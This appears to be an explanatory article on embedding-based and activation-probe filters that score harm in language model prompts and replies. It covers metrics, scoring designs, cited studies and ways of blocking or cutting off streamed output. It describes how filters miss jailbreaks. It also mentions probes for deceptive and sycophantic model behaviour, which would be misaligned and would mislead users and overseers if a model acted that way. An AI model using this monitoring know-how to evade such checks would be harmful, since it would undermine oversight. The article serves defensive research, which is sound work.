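# Embedding-based filters on language model outputs: what they catch and what they miss

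## What is an embedding-based filter, and how is it judged?

An embedding-based filter is a program that checks text for harmful content. A small model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A further step turns the embedding into a harm score, and the system blocks or removes the text if the score passes a set limit. Developers run these filters alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to check what users ask and what the model writes.

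The language model that writes the text, called the generator, produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It reads the user's prompt, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one and adds it to the text. It then repeats the process with the longer text. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred repetitions.

Developers already train generators to refuse harmful requests, using human ratings of replies, examples of harmless behaviour and training data with harmful material removed. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, describes filtering as an additional layer that acts later, when a user asks a question. The argument for adding this layer is that training can fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current training methods do not hold up well enough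 against malicious users. Such users write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A separate filter is also easier to revise than the generator. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic trained filters on synthetic examples generated from written rules about which content is permitted and which is forbidden. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain only the filter.

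### Embeddings and similarity

*Embeddings*, in Google's online machine learning course, defines an embedding as a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents a piece of data, placed so that similar items lie close together. The model that computes the vector is called an encoder. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt filter built on the encoder BGE-small, which has 33 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). BGE-small represents each text, whether a short question or a long paragraph, as a vector of 384 numbers.

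The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. Vectors that point the same way score 1, those at right angles score 0, and those that point in opposite directions score −1.

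*Semantic Textual Similarity*, a documentation page for the Sentence Transformers encoder library, gives similarity scores for some everyday sentences. "The new movie is awesome" scores 0.89 with "The new movie is so great" and 0.05 with "The dog plays in the garden". Shared words could explain much of that gap. "The cat sits outside" and "The dog plays in the garden" are better evidence that the encoder captures meaning, because they share only the word "the" but still score 0.28.

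Texts on the same subject often have embeddings that lie close together, even when the texts take different positions. Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, note that sentences which contradict each other are likely to be about the same topic. They chose an encoder that had not been trained to spot contradictions, because their filter needed to group texts by category of harm. An embedding by itself doesn't show whether a text is harmful, so the filter also needs a classifier head, a small model trained on labelled examples to turn an embedding into a harm score.

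### Where the filter stands

A filter can check the prompt, the reply, or the exchange, meaning the two together. A filter on the prompt runs before the generator starts its reply, so blocking the prompt saves the computation needed to write it. However, the prompt alone doesn't show whether the generator would have refused anyway. A filter on the reply checks what the user would receive, but it lacks the context of the prompt. For example, "Yes, but double the amount" is harmless in answer to a question about pancake batter but may be harmful in answer to one about sleeping pills.

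Anthropic has tried all three positions. Its system of 2025 had one filter for prompts and another that saw only replies. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single exchange filter, which assesses the prompt first and then reassesses the conversation as the generator produces tokens, a batch at a time. Replies that looked innocent in isolation became easier to recognise beside the prompts that had drawn them out. The new arrangement cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to read the replies. (Both of these systems used language models as filters and not embeddings, but the choice of position is the same.)

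The meaning of a test result also depends on where the filter sits. Ahmed et al., Zheng et al. and Kramár et al. all scored prompts. Zheng et al. say their method could also filter a model's outputs, but they did not test this. A filter that recognises a request for a bomb recipe may still be unable to tell the recipe from a refusal, since both are about bombs.

A study can test a filter on whole exchanges but judge it by labels that come from the prompts alone. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, a study from the accounting firm PwC, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) scored prompts and replies together on 42,899 test exchanges. They took the harm labels from the benchmarks that supplied the prompts, and nobody labelled the replies.

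### What counts as harmful

Published lists of harms overlap a good deal. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, started with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Nvidia's AEGIS dataset has 13, including harassment, threats, privacy, and "Needs Caution", which covers ambiguous text. Nvidia then trained two versions of Llama Guard on this data, a permissive one that treats "Needs Caution" as safe and a defensive one that treats it as unsafe. The same sentence can therefore pass one version and fail the other even when both work as intended.

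The developer's policy sets the line between harmful and safe outputs, and a filter enforces whatever policy its training data or instructions express. These policies differ widely in practice. Jeon and colleagues had seven automatic judges, all language models, label about 563,000 exchanges as harmful or safe. Their agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. Much of the disagreement was systematic. Judges built to check whether the generator had complied with a request diverged from judges built to match text against a list of harms. Any figure for how much harm a filter catches therefore depends on the labels used to measure it.

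### Three families of filter

An embedding-based filter, in the strict sense, consists of an external encoder and a classifier head. It processes the text itself and needs no access to the generator, so it can be used with any model, including one that a company rents from a supplier. An activation probe needs no separate encoder. As the generator processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token, and the probe is a small classifier that takes these as input. Kramár and colleagues point out that the generator has already computed the activations, so the only added computation is the probe's own. However, the probe can be used only by someone with access to the generator's internals, and it works only on the generator for which its developer trained it. A guard model is a full language model, often with billions of parameters, that a developer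 has fine-tuned or prompted to judge whether text is harmful. It can follow written instructions and take context into account, but checking everything with a model as capable as the generator could double the cost of the service.

BGE-small has 33 million parameters, about one two-hundredth of the 7 billion in WildGuard, a commonly tested guard model. Speed is harder to compare because each research group times its filters on its own equipment. The table below collects delays from two papers already described and three others. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a text's embedding with stored reference points. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tests activation probes on prompts. *RealGuard* (2026) presents a guard model and times several competitors.

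| Filter | Family | Parameters | Delay per text | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-small with reference points | external encoder | 33 million | 11 ms | Li and colleagues |
| BGE-small with logistic regression | external encoder | 33 million | 53 ms | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Ettin-150M | external encoder | 150 million | 16 ms | Jeon and colleagues |
| Ettin-400M | external encoder | 400 million | 20 ms | Jeon and colleagues |
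| Linear probe | activation probe | uses the generator | 4 ms extra, 26 ms alone | Llorente-Saguer |
| WildGuard | guard model | 7 billion | 50 ms | Llorente-Saguer |
| Llama Guard 3 | guard model | 8 billion | 74 ms | Llorente-Saguer |
| Llama Guard 3 | guard model | 8 billion | 29 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Llama Guard 4 | guard model | 12 billion | 917 ms | Jeon and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 | guard model | 12 billion | 62 ms | *RealGuard* |

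Llama Guard 4 is fifteen times slower in one paper than in another, and BGE-small's speed varies fivefold even though both groups ran it on the same type of graphics processor. Speeds are therefore only comparable within a single study, where the small filters are clearly faster. Jeon and colleagues, for example, report 16 ms against 917 ms. Memory claims need similar care. Li and colleagues compare 3.2 megabytes for their filter with 14 gigabytes for WildGuard, but the smaller figure covers only the stored reference points and leaves out the encoder.

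### Measuring a filter

Suppose a filter gives each of 1,000 replies a score between 0 and 1, and people have already established that 100 of the replies are harmful and 900 are harmless. The filter flags every reply that scores above a threshold. The invented figures below show the results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful replies flagged (of 100) | Harmless replies flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
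|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 85% | 0.63 |

Recall is the share of harmful replies that the filter flags. At the middle threshold it flags 80 of 100, so recall is 80% and 20 harmful replies get through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision depends on the mix of replies as well as on the filter, and it falls as harmful replies become rarer.

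Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a filter when most text is harmless. A filter that never flagged anything would judge 900 of these 1,000 replies correctly and score 90%. Google advises against using accuracy for such imbalanced data.

The table shows the main trade-off in setting the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 15 more harmful replies but wrongly flags 135 more harmless ones. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 wrongly flags 36 fewer harmless replies but misses 30 more harmful ones. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once; that requires a filter that better separates harmful replies from harmless ones.

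F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). When the two are far apart, F1 is close to the lower one. Having a single number makes it convenient to rank filters, but the ranking is sometimes misleading about which one to use. In the test by Jeon and colleagues, the smaller encoder had a recall of 58% and a precision of 52%, for an F1 of 0.55. The larger had a recall of 85% and a precision of 30%, for an F1 of 0.45. The smaller encoder had the better F1, but it missed 42% of the harmful exchanges, while the larger missed 15%. A developer who sends every flagged text to a second check would probably prefer the larger.

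AUC, short for area under the curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Google's *Classification* explains that the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect filter gives 1. Joining the three settings in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.94. The 1,000 replies contain 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless reply, so the harmful reply scores higher in roughly 84,600 of them.

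Values below 0.5 also occur. Li and colleagues measured 0.34 for the smallest version of ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, on requests from the HarmBench collection. They attribute the result to ShieldGemma's list of harms, which leaves out copyright violation and phishing, both of which HarmBench includes. The choice of test texts matters at least as much. Llorente-Saguer tested a larger ShieldGemma on 200 HarmBench requests and obtained 0.99 when the harmless texts were everyday instructions, but 0.82 when they were prompts that sound dangerous.

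A filter with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates a busy service needs. Over all of Llorente-Saguer's test prompts, the larger ShieldGemma had an AUC of 0.94, the same as the invented filter above, but at a false-positive rate of 1% its recall was 30%, compared with 50% for the invented filter. WildGuard, with an AUC of 0.998, caught 99.6% of harmful prompts at that rate. Llorente-Saguer therefore recommends that researchers report recall at a low, fixed false-positive rate alongside AUC.

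The choice of threshold depends on how serious misses and false alarms are. Ahmed and colleagues used a default threshold of 0.25, which gave their best classifier head a recall of 95.9% on prompts. Lowering it to 0.03 raised recall to 98.7%. They also report that none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.03. This is hard to reconcile with their results at 0.25, where almost 5% of the flagged prompts were harmless, because any prompt flagged at 0.25 would also be flagged at 0.03. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, and gave the most weight to false alarms on text unrelated to the harm in question. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the share of ordinary conversations that the filter could refuse at 0.1%, measured on a public collection of real chats, and set the threshold to match.

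## How does the filter turn text into a harm score?

The encoder reduces a text to a single vector, and a scoring rule turns that vector into a harm score. The simplest rules compare the vector with stored examples, while others apply weights learned from labelled text. Developers can also retrain the encoder, or take the vector from the generator's activations instead of using an encoder.

The designs are easier to compare with a small invented example, in which embeddings have two entries instead of the hundreds or thousands in real ones. The text being tested has the embedding q = (0.8, 0.6). The developer has two examples of harmful text, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and two of safe text, with embeddings (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). All five vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product.

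### From token vectors to one embedding

An encoder first produces a vector for every token, and a pooling step combines these into one. Mean pooling takes their average. For n tokens with vectors h₁ to hₙ:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

If a text's three tokens have the vectors (1.2, 0.3), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.6), their mean is (0.8, 0.6), which is q in the example. Many filters then divide e by its length. Ahmed and colleagues do this so that their filter's decisions depend on a vector's direction, not its length.

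Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, so a short harmful passage in a long text has little effect on the embedding. Max pooling takes the largest value across all tokens at each position of the vector. BERT, a widely used family of encoders, also adds a special token to every text, and the developer can use that token's vector alone as the embedding. Zheng and colleagues considered all three methods and got their best result with mean pooling.

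Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector. It is an option for generators, which read from left to right, so the final token is the only one whose vector can reflect the whole text. Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token:

αᵢ = exp(a · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a · hⱼ)

e = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The filter learns the vector a during training and gives more weight to tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several pooling methods on conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage, such as requests for medical advice. Attention pooling, mean pooling and a method that weights tokens by their own scores did best, while last-token pooling consistently did poorly. They think this is probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend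 on all of its tokens.

### Comparing a text with stored examples

The simplest scoring rule uses a bank of known harmful texts and takes the closest match:

score(q) = the largest cos(q, hᵢ) over all harmful examples hᵢ

In the example, q has a similarity of 0.80 with (1, 0) and 0.96 with (0.6, 0.8), so it scores 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, the filter flags it. The nearest safe example has a similarity of 0.60 with q, but a filter whose bank holds only harmful text doesn't use that similarity.

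*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes how to build such a bank. The developer collects attack prompts from public repositories, research datasets and the organisation's own security tests, runs them through one encoder, and stores the vectors with labels. The same encoder then embeds each new prompt, and the filter looks for close matches in the bank. When a new kind of attack appears, the developer adds its embedding to the bank without retraining anything.

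A bank can also contain harmless text. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) stored both jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. Their filter finds the k stored prompts closest to a new one, gives each jailbreak among them a positive score and each ordinary prompt a negative score, and averages the scores. They tried values of k from 1 to 10, and the best were 1 and 10. In the invented example, two of the three texts closest to q are harmful and one is safe, so the average is positive.

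Adding a harmful example to the bank can make the filter flag safe text. Suppose the developer discovers a harmful text at (−0.28, 0.96). The filter missed it because its closest match in the bank gave it a score of only 0.60. Once this text is in the bank, any copy of it scores 1 and paraphrases should score nearly as high. But the score of the safe text at (0, 1) rises from 0.80 to 0.96, so a filter with a threshold of 0.95 now flags it.

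#### Distance to a centroid

A centroid filter replaces all the examples of a class with their average:

c = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

With the original four examples, the harmful centroid is (0.8, 0.4) and the safe one is (−0.3, 0.9). q has a similarity of about 0.98 to the first and 0.32 to the second, so it again looks harmful. The filter needs to store only these two vectors, regardless of the number of examples.

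The centroid can also represent acceptable text instead of harmful text. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built a filter for a chatbot that answers questions about Japanese export controls. They averaged the embeddings of 86 suitable questions, and the filter refuses any question whose similarity to that average is too low. This design needs no examples of harm to form its centroid, but it makes sense only for a service with a narrow subject.

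Averaging works badly when a class contains several separate groups. If the developer adds the new harmful text at (−0.28, 0.96) to the harmful examples, the harmful centroid moves to about (0.44, 0.59). The new text has a similarity of 0.60 with that centroid and almost 1.00 with the safe one, so the filter would pass it even though it is one of the harmful examples.

#### The nearest safe and unsafe anchors

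HoloAegis, the filter that Li and colleagues built, falls between a full bank and a single centroid. An algorithm called K-means sorts the safe training texts into as many as 300 groups with similar embeddings, and the average of each group becomes an anchor. The unsafe texts go through the same process. The filter then measures how far a new text q lies from a set of anchors A:

U(q; A) = −τ log[ (1/k) Σ exp((q · a − 1) / τ) ]

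The sum runs over the k anchors in A that are nearest to q. The constant τ controls how far the very nearest anchors dominate the result. U is 0 when all k anchors coincide with q and rises as they move away. The final score is the difference between the two distances:

ΔU(q) = U(q; unsafe anchors) − U(q; safe anchors)

A low ΔU means the text is closer to the unsafe anchors, so this filter flags scores *below* its threshold. With k = 1, the logarithm and exponential cancel and U is 1 − q · a. If the four example texts serve as anchors, q is 0.04 from the nearest unsafe anchor and 0.40 from the nearest safe one, so ΔU is −0.36. Li and colleagues used k = 10 and τ = 0.05. The exact values made little difference on real user prompts from the ToxicChat collection, where AUC varied by less than 0.012 across all the combinations they tried.

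The safe anchors remove the false alarm that the enlarged bank produced. The safe text at (0, 1) is 0.04 from the new harmful example but 0 from its own anchor, so its ΔU is +0.04, on the safe side of zero. Li and colleagues again used ToxicChat prompts to compare their method with a simple similarity threshold on the raw toxic examples. Their method had an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.904 for the threshold. When they cut the toxic share of the training texts from 7.5% to 1%, the AUCs fell to 0.931 and 0.843, respectively.

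### Learning weights from labelled text

A classifier head learns which directions in the embedding go with harm. The simplest one is logistic regression, which developers usually train on a frozen encoder, meaning one whose parameters stay fixed. For an embedding x:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of the embedding, and b is a constant. The outer function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With w = (3, −1) and b = −1, the example text gives w · q + b = 2.4 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.8, so p is about 0.69.

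Training finds w and b by adjusting them slightly, many times, to reduce the total penalty over all the labelled texts. The head scores each text, and the penalty is −log p if the text is labelled harmful or −log(1 − p) if it is labelled safe. For q, the penalty would be 0.37 if the label were "harmful" and 1.17 if it were "safe".

The points where w · x + b = 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and the equivalent in more. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes w · x + b as the signed distance from this boundary, multiplied by the length of w. The score changes only when x moves towards or away from the boundary. The head in the example gives the two harmful texts 0.88 and 0.50, and the two safe texts 0.12 and 0.03, so any threshold between 0.12 and 0.50 separates the harmful texts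 from the safe ones.

A single flat boundary can't separate every arrangement of harmful and safe examples. The new harmful text at (−0.28, 0.96) lies between the two safe ones on the circle of length-1 vectors, so any straight line that puts it on the same side as the other harmful texts also puts at least one safe text there. A bank or a set of anchors can handle this case because its boundary can bend around individual examples. A filter that compares two centroids can't, because its boundary is also flat for vectors of length 1. The problem is less severe in practice because an embedding with 384 entries gives a flat boundary far more ways to separate the classes.

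Developers can also use heads with curved or stepped boundaries. Galinkin and Sablotny tested small neural networks and two methods based on decision trees. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, performed best with three of their four encoders. A neural network performed best with the fourth, reaching an F1 of 0.82 on prompts, compared with 0.79 for a bank that used the same embeddings.

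An encoder can serve several heads at once. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the Singapore government runs on both prompts and replies. An encoder from OpenAI turns each text into 3,072 numbers. Six heads then score different categories of harm, and a seventh gives an overall verdict. Each category head has two outputs, one for any breach and one for a severe breach, so the filter can distinguish a discriminatory remark from hate speech. Retraining the heads takes less than two minutes. But OpenAI controls the encoder, and a new version could make retraining necessary.

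### Fine-tuning the encoder

A frozen encoder places texts by their general meaning, which may not match the distinction the filter has to make. In the example, the harmful text at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.80 with the safe text at (0, 1) but only 0.60 with the other harmful text. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's parameters so that texts with the same label move closer together.

Zheng and colleagues did this with a method called triplet loss. Each training step takes a text A, a text P with the same label and a text N with a different one:

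L = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin, 1 by default. Suppose A is the harmful text at (0.6, 0.8), P is the other harmful text and N is the safe text at (0, 1). The straight-line distance from A is 0.89 to P and 0.63 to N, so L is 1.26. Training changes the encoder to reduce L, which moves A and P closer together and N farther away. L reaches 0 when N is at least m farther from A than P is. After the encoder is trained, a separate classifier learns to label its embeddings.

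Zheng and colleagues found that keeping the categories of harm separate during training helped slightly. Accuracy on prompts was 88.1% with separate categories and 87.5% with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". But some categories were tiny. The 8,637 training prompts included 1,824 about criminal planning, 22 threats and one case of fraud. The fraud prompt had no partner with the same label, so it could never take the place of A in a triplet.

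Fine-tuning takes more computing than training a head, and it changes every embedding, so the developer must also rebuild any bank or head built on the old ones. In a pilot test, Tan and colleagues trained heads on OpenAI's frozen embeddings in a minute on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning a different encoder took three hours on a graphics processor, and the resulting filter had a lower F1 (74 out of 100, compared with 83). OpenAI's encoder may have been better to begin with, so the test doesn't show that fine-tuning was useless.

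### Reading the generator's activations

An activation probe applies the same kinds of rule to a vector from inside the generator. The generator processes text in layers, and each layer produces an activation vector for every token. Tsatsos took the vectors from one layer, averaged them over the last eight tokens of a prompt and trained a logistic regression on the average. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, used only the last token's vector from the final layer and passed its 4,096 numbers through a six-layer neural network.

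The choice of layer affects how well a probe works, so developers usually test several on held-out data. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use every layer instead. Their filter, SIREN, averages the activations in each layer over the tokens and trains a linear probe on each layer's average. It keeps the entries that these probes weight most heavily, and gives more influence to layers whose probes did well on validation data. A small neural network then turns the combined entries into a score. They trained and tested SIREN on existing collections of prompts and replies, so the model was reading text written by people or other models.

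The probe equivalent of the centroid filter takes the average activation for harmful examples, μ⁺, and for safe ones, μ⁻, and scores a text by the dot product (μ⁺ − μ⁻) · x. In the two-dimensional example, q scores 0.58. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared this method with logistic regression on one generator. Logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes conversations better, but the difference of averages was better at detecting sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief.

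With a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average of the activations. A developer can therefore keep each token's score and combine the scores in other ways. Suppose four tokens score −1, 3, −1 and −1. The mean is 0 and the maximum is 3. Kramár and colleagues also tested a moving average, which starts at 0, adds half of each new score to half of the running average, and keeps the highest value reached, here 1.25. Another of their designs takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Cunningham and colleagues averaged scores over a sliding window when they trained a probe on exchanges, so that one token's unusually high score could not cause a whole reply to be flagged.

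#### What the generator's context adds

The activation for each token depends on all the tokens before it, including the developer's instructions, earlier messages and the user's prompt, so a probe on the reply has access to that context without reprocessing it. This is useful for one of the test sets that Bajwa and Poesio used, which has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The two versions differ only in the instructions at the start, and the question and reply are identical. Bajwa and Poesio applied their probes to the reply tokens alone. The activations for those tokens can differ between the two versions, whereas an external encoder that received only the reply would have to give both the same score.

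The developer could instead give the external encoder the whole conversation. Its embedding would then reflect the context too, but not how the generator had processed it. Khatri and colleagues argue that this matters for security because an external filter works from prompts and replies that an attacker can see, while the activations are hidden from outsiders.

The generator's reaction to a prompt can also mislead a probe. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines a monitor built from 100 harmful requests that the generator had refused and 100 harmless ones that it had answered. A probe built from such data can't separate harm from refusal, because the two always occur together. The monitor's original recipe also adds harmful requests that the generator had answered, but these were so few that refused requests still made up at least 95%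 of the harmful examples for 14 of 15 generators. A probe that has learned to detect refusal may give low scores to the harmful requests that the generator is about to answer.

#### Why each generator needs its own probe

Two generators can represent the same texts in a similar way but with completely different numbers. Suppose a second generator arranges the texts as in the example but rotated by 90 degrees. The vector q becomes (−0.6, 0.8), and the similarities between texts stay the same, but the head with w = (3, −1) and b = −1 gives q a score of 0.03 instead of 0.69. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, observed this effect in real models. They moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activation vectors are the same length, and the probes did no better than guessing.

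Their solution uses the fact that similarities survive a rotation. They chose a fixed set of anchor texts, 600 in the safety tests, and described each new text by its angles to the anchors:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, a₆₀₀)]

A probe trained on these angles can work with another generator, without new labels, once that generator has processed the anchors. Bakker and Louizos tested the method on generators' replies, using Llama Guard 3 to label each exchange. Moving a probe to another generator lowered AUC from 0.95 to 0.86 on replies to BeaverTails prompts and from 0.88 to 0.84 on replies to ToxicChat prompts. Results were much worse for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a model from outside the group that supplied the probes, with an AUC of 0.58 on BeaverTails and 0.67 on ToxicChat. The BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because few of the replies were unsafe. A developer would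 still do better to train a new probe for an unrelated generator.

A probe is easier to reuse within one family of models. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which had learned only to predict text, and applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by no more than 0.027 on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless and harmful requests use the same alarming words. One reason is that after a rotation of 30 degrees, 87% of the distance between safe and unsafe prompts still lies along the old direction. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, though, so a probe that keeps its AUC may still need a new threshold.

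### Labelled data and the threshold

All of these designs need labelled examples. Even HoloAegis, which Li and colleagues call "training-free" because it doesn't adjust any weights, needs labelled text to form its anchors. Researchers have used vastly different amounts of labelled text.

| Design | Labelled examples | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Stored bank, and heads on the same embeddings | 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts | Galinkin and Sablotny |
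| Centroid of permitted questions | 86 permitted and 86 other questions | Rzepka and colleagues |
| Safe and unsafe anchors | as few as 95 harmful prompts, for jailbreaks | Li and colleagues |
| Heads on a frozen encoder | 30,568 prompts | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Heads on a frozen encoder | 26,207 texts, mostly online comments | Tan and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 9,674 prompts | Zheng and colleagues |
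| Linear activation probe | 450 prompts | Tsatsos |
| Six-layer activation probe | three separate datasets, of about 26,000, 100,000 and 364,000 examples | Khatri and colleagues |

Where the training examples come from can matter more than how many there are. Tan and colleagues' heads had an average F1 of 80 out of 100 when trained only on comments from Singapore, but 45 when trained only on public English datasets. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations and found that adding 32 examples from the setting where the probes would be used improved them significantly.

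Developers set the threshold on validation data, which are labelled texts that they hold back while building the filter. They score these texts with the filter, try different thresholds, and keep the one that best meets a chosen goal. They then measure how well the finished filter works on a separate test set. Li and colleagues held back 15% of their training data for validation. Rzepka and colleagues instead chose the threshold on the same 172 questions that they had used to build the filter. The permitted questions among them had helped to determine the centroid, so they probably lie closer to it than new questions would, which could make the threshold too strict.

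The best threshold depends heavily on how each kind of error is weighted. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on unrelated text, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, if misses and false alarms count equally, the average error is 12.5% at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, and 25.5% at 0.8. With weights of 5 for misses and 50 for false alarms, the averages at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 18.6%, 6.4% and 5.5%, so 0.8 is the best of the three, even though it misses half of the harmful texts. Kramár and colleagues also took their validation and test prompts from different sources, so that they would not tune the threshold to the kind of text in the final test.

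The same text q scores 0.96 against the bank, −0.36 with the anchors and 0.69 with the logistic head, so a threshold set for one design can't be reused for another. The logistic head's score of 0.69 doesn't mean that 69% of such texts are harmful. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, trained their logistic regression with equal total weight on harmful and harmless prompts. In a service where harmful prompts are rare, a prompt that scores 0.69 on such a head is much less than 69% likely to be harmful.

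## What can a system do with the score while text is being written?

A system can wait for the finished reply and block it if the score is too high. It can also have the generator try again, draw several replies and keep the safest, stop a reply partway through, or change which tokens the generator is likely to pick. Acting earlier usually shortens the user's wait, but it gives the filter less text to score.

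| Action | Delay | Extra computing | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a finished reply | the whole reply, plus one check | one check | the full reply or a refusal |
| Write it again | one more reply per retry | one reply and one check per retry | a longer wait, then a reply |
| Draw several and keep the safest | about one reply, if drawn in parallel | several replies and checks | one reply |
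| Cut off a streamed reply | about a sentence | a check per sentence or per token | text that may stop partway |
| Reweight the next token | the scorer's time at every token | the scorer runs at every token | an ordinary-looking reply |
| Adjust the prompt's embeddings | several seconds | dozens of trial replies | an ordinary-looking reply |

### Finished replies

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested blocking on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model. An encoder with a classifier head scored each exchange, and the system replaced the reply with a fixed refusal if the score reached 0.5. The generator took about 8 seconds to write a reply of up to 256 tokens, and the user has to wait that long before seeing anything. The check adds only about 0.1 seconds.

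With this filter, the share of jailbreak prompts that ended in a harmful exchange fell only from 98% to 90%. Abdulkadir used the same classifier to block replies and to grade the results, and warns that the grading therefore shares the filter's blind spots. The 90% is odd, because the system had already replaced every reply that scored 0.5 or more. The classifier was probably flagging many of the replacement refusals, because the exchange still included the jailbreak prompt. The test was also noisy, with only 50 prompts of each kind. On malware requests, for example, a threshold of 0.8 appeared to leave less harm than 0.5 (38% against 44%), although it blocks fewer replies.

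The system can discard a flagged reply and have the generator write another, instead of refusing the request. The generator picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a second attempt usually differs from the first. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being flagged, the system needs 1.1 attempts on average to get an unflagged reply. If the chance is 90%, it needs ten, so developers limit the number of attempts.

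Retrying also lets through more harm than refusing does. The invented filter from the first section flags 80% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones. If a prompt draws a harmful reply half the time, then out of 1,000 first attempts, 100 harmful and 475 harmless replies pass. A system that refuses whenever the filter flags a reply delivers harmful text 10% of the time. A system that retries until a reply passes delivers harmful text 17% of the time (100 out of 575), because every retry is another chance for the filter to miss.

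Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, combined retrying with selection. Their system drew up to four continuations of a prompt, scored each for toxicity with a fine-tuned BERT encoder, and stopped at the first one that scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the lowest-scoring of the four, so it still returned toxic text when all four were toxic. They graded the results with a different classifier, the widely used Perspective API, which was trained on online comments. The share of prompts for which at least one of 25 outputs scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 5% among non-toxic prompts, and from 87% to 31% among toxic ones.

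### Cutting off a reply as it streams

Most chat services stream their replies, showing the text as the generator writes it. *NExT-Guard* (2026) points out that checking the finished text is then too late, because the user may already have read the harmful part. A streaming filter has to check the text while it is being written.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds each new sentence in a hidden buffer until a filter has checked it. While the generator writes the next sentence, the filter checks everything so far. If the text passes, the system shows the user the buffered sentence; otherwise, it stops the generator and never shows that sentence. SentGuard is a guard model with 4 billion parameters, but an embedding-based filter could use the same buffer.

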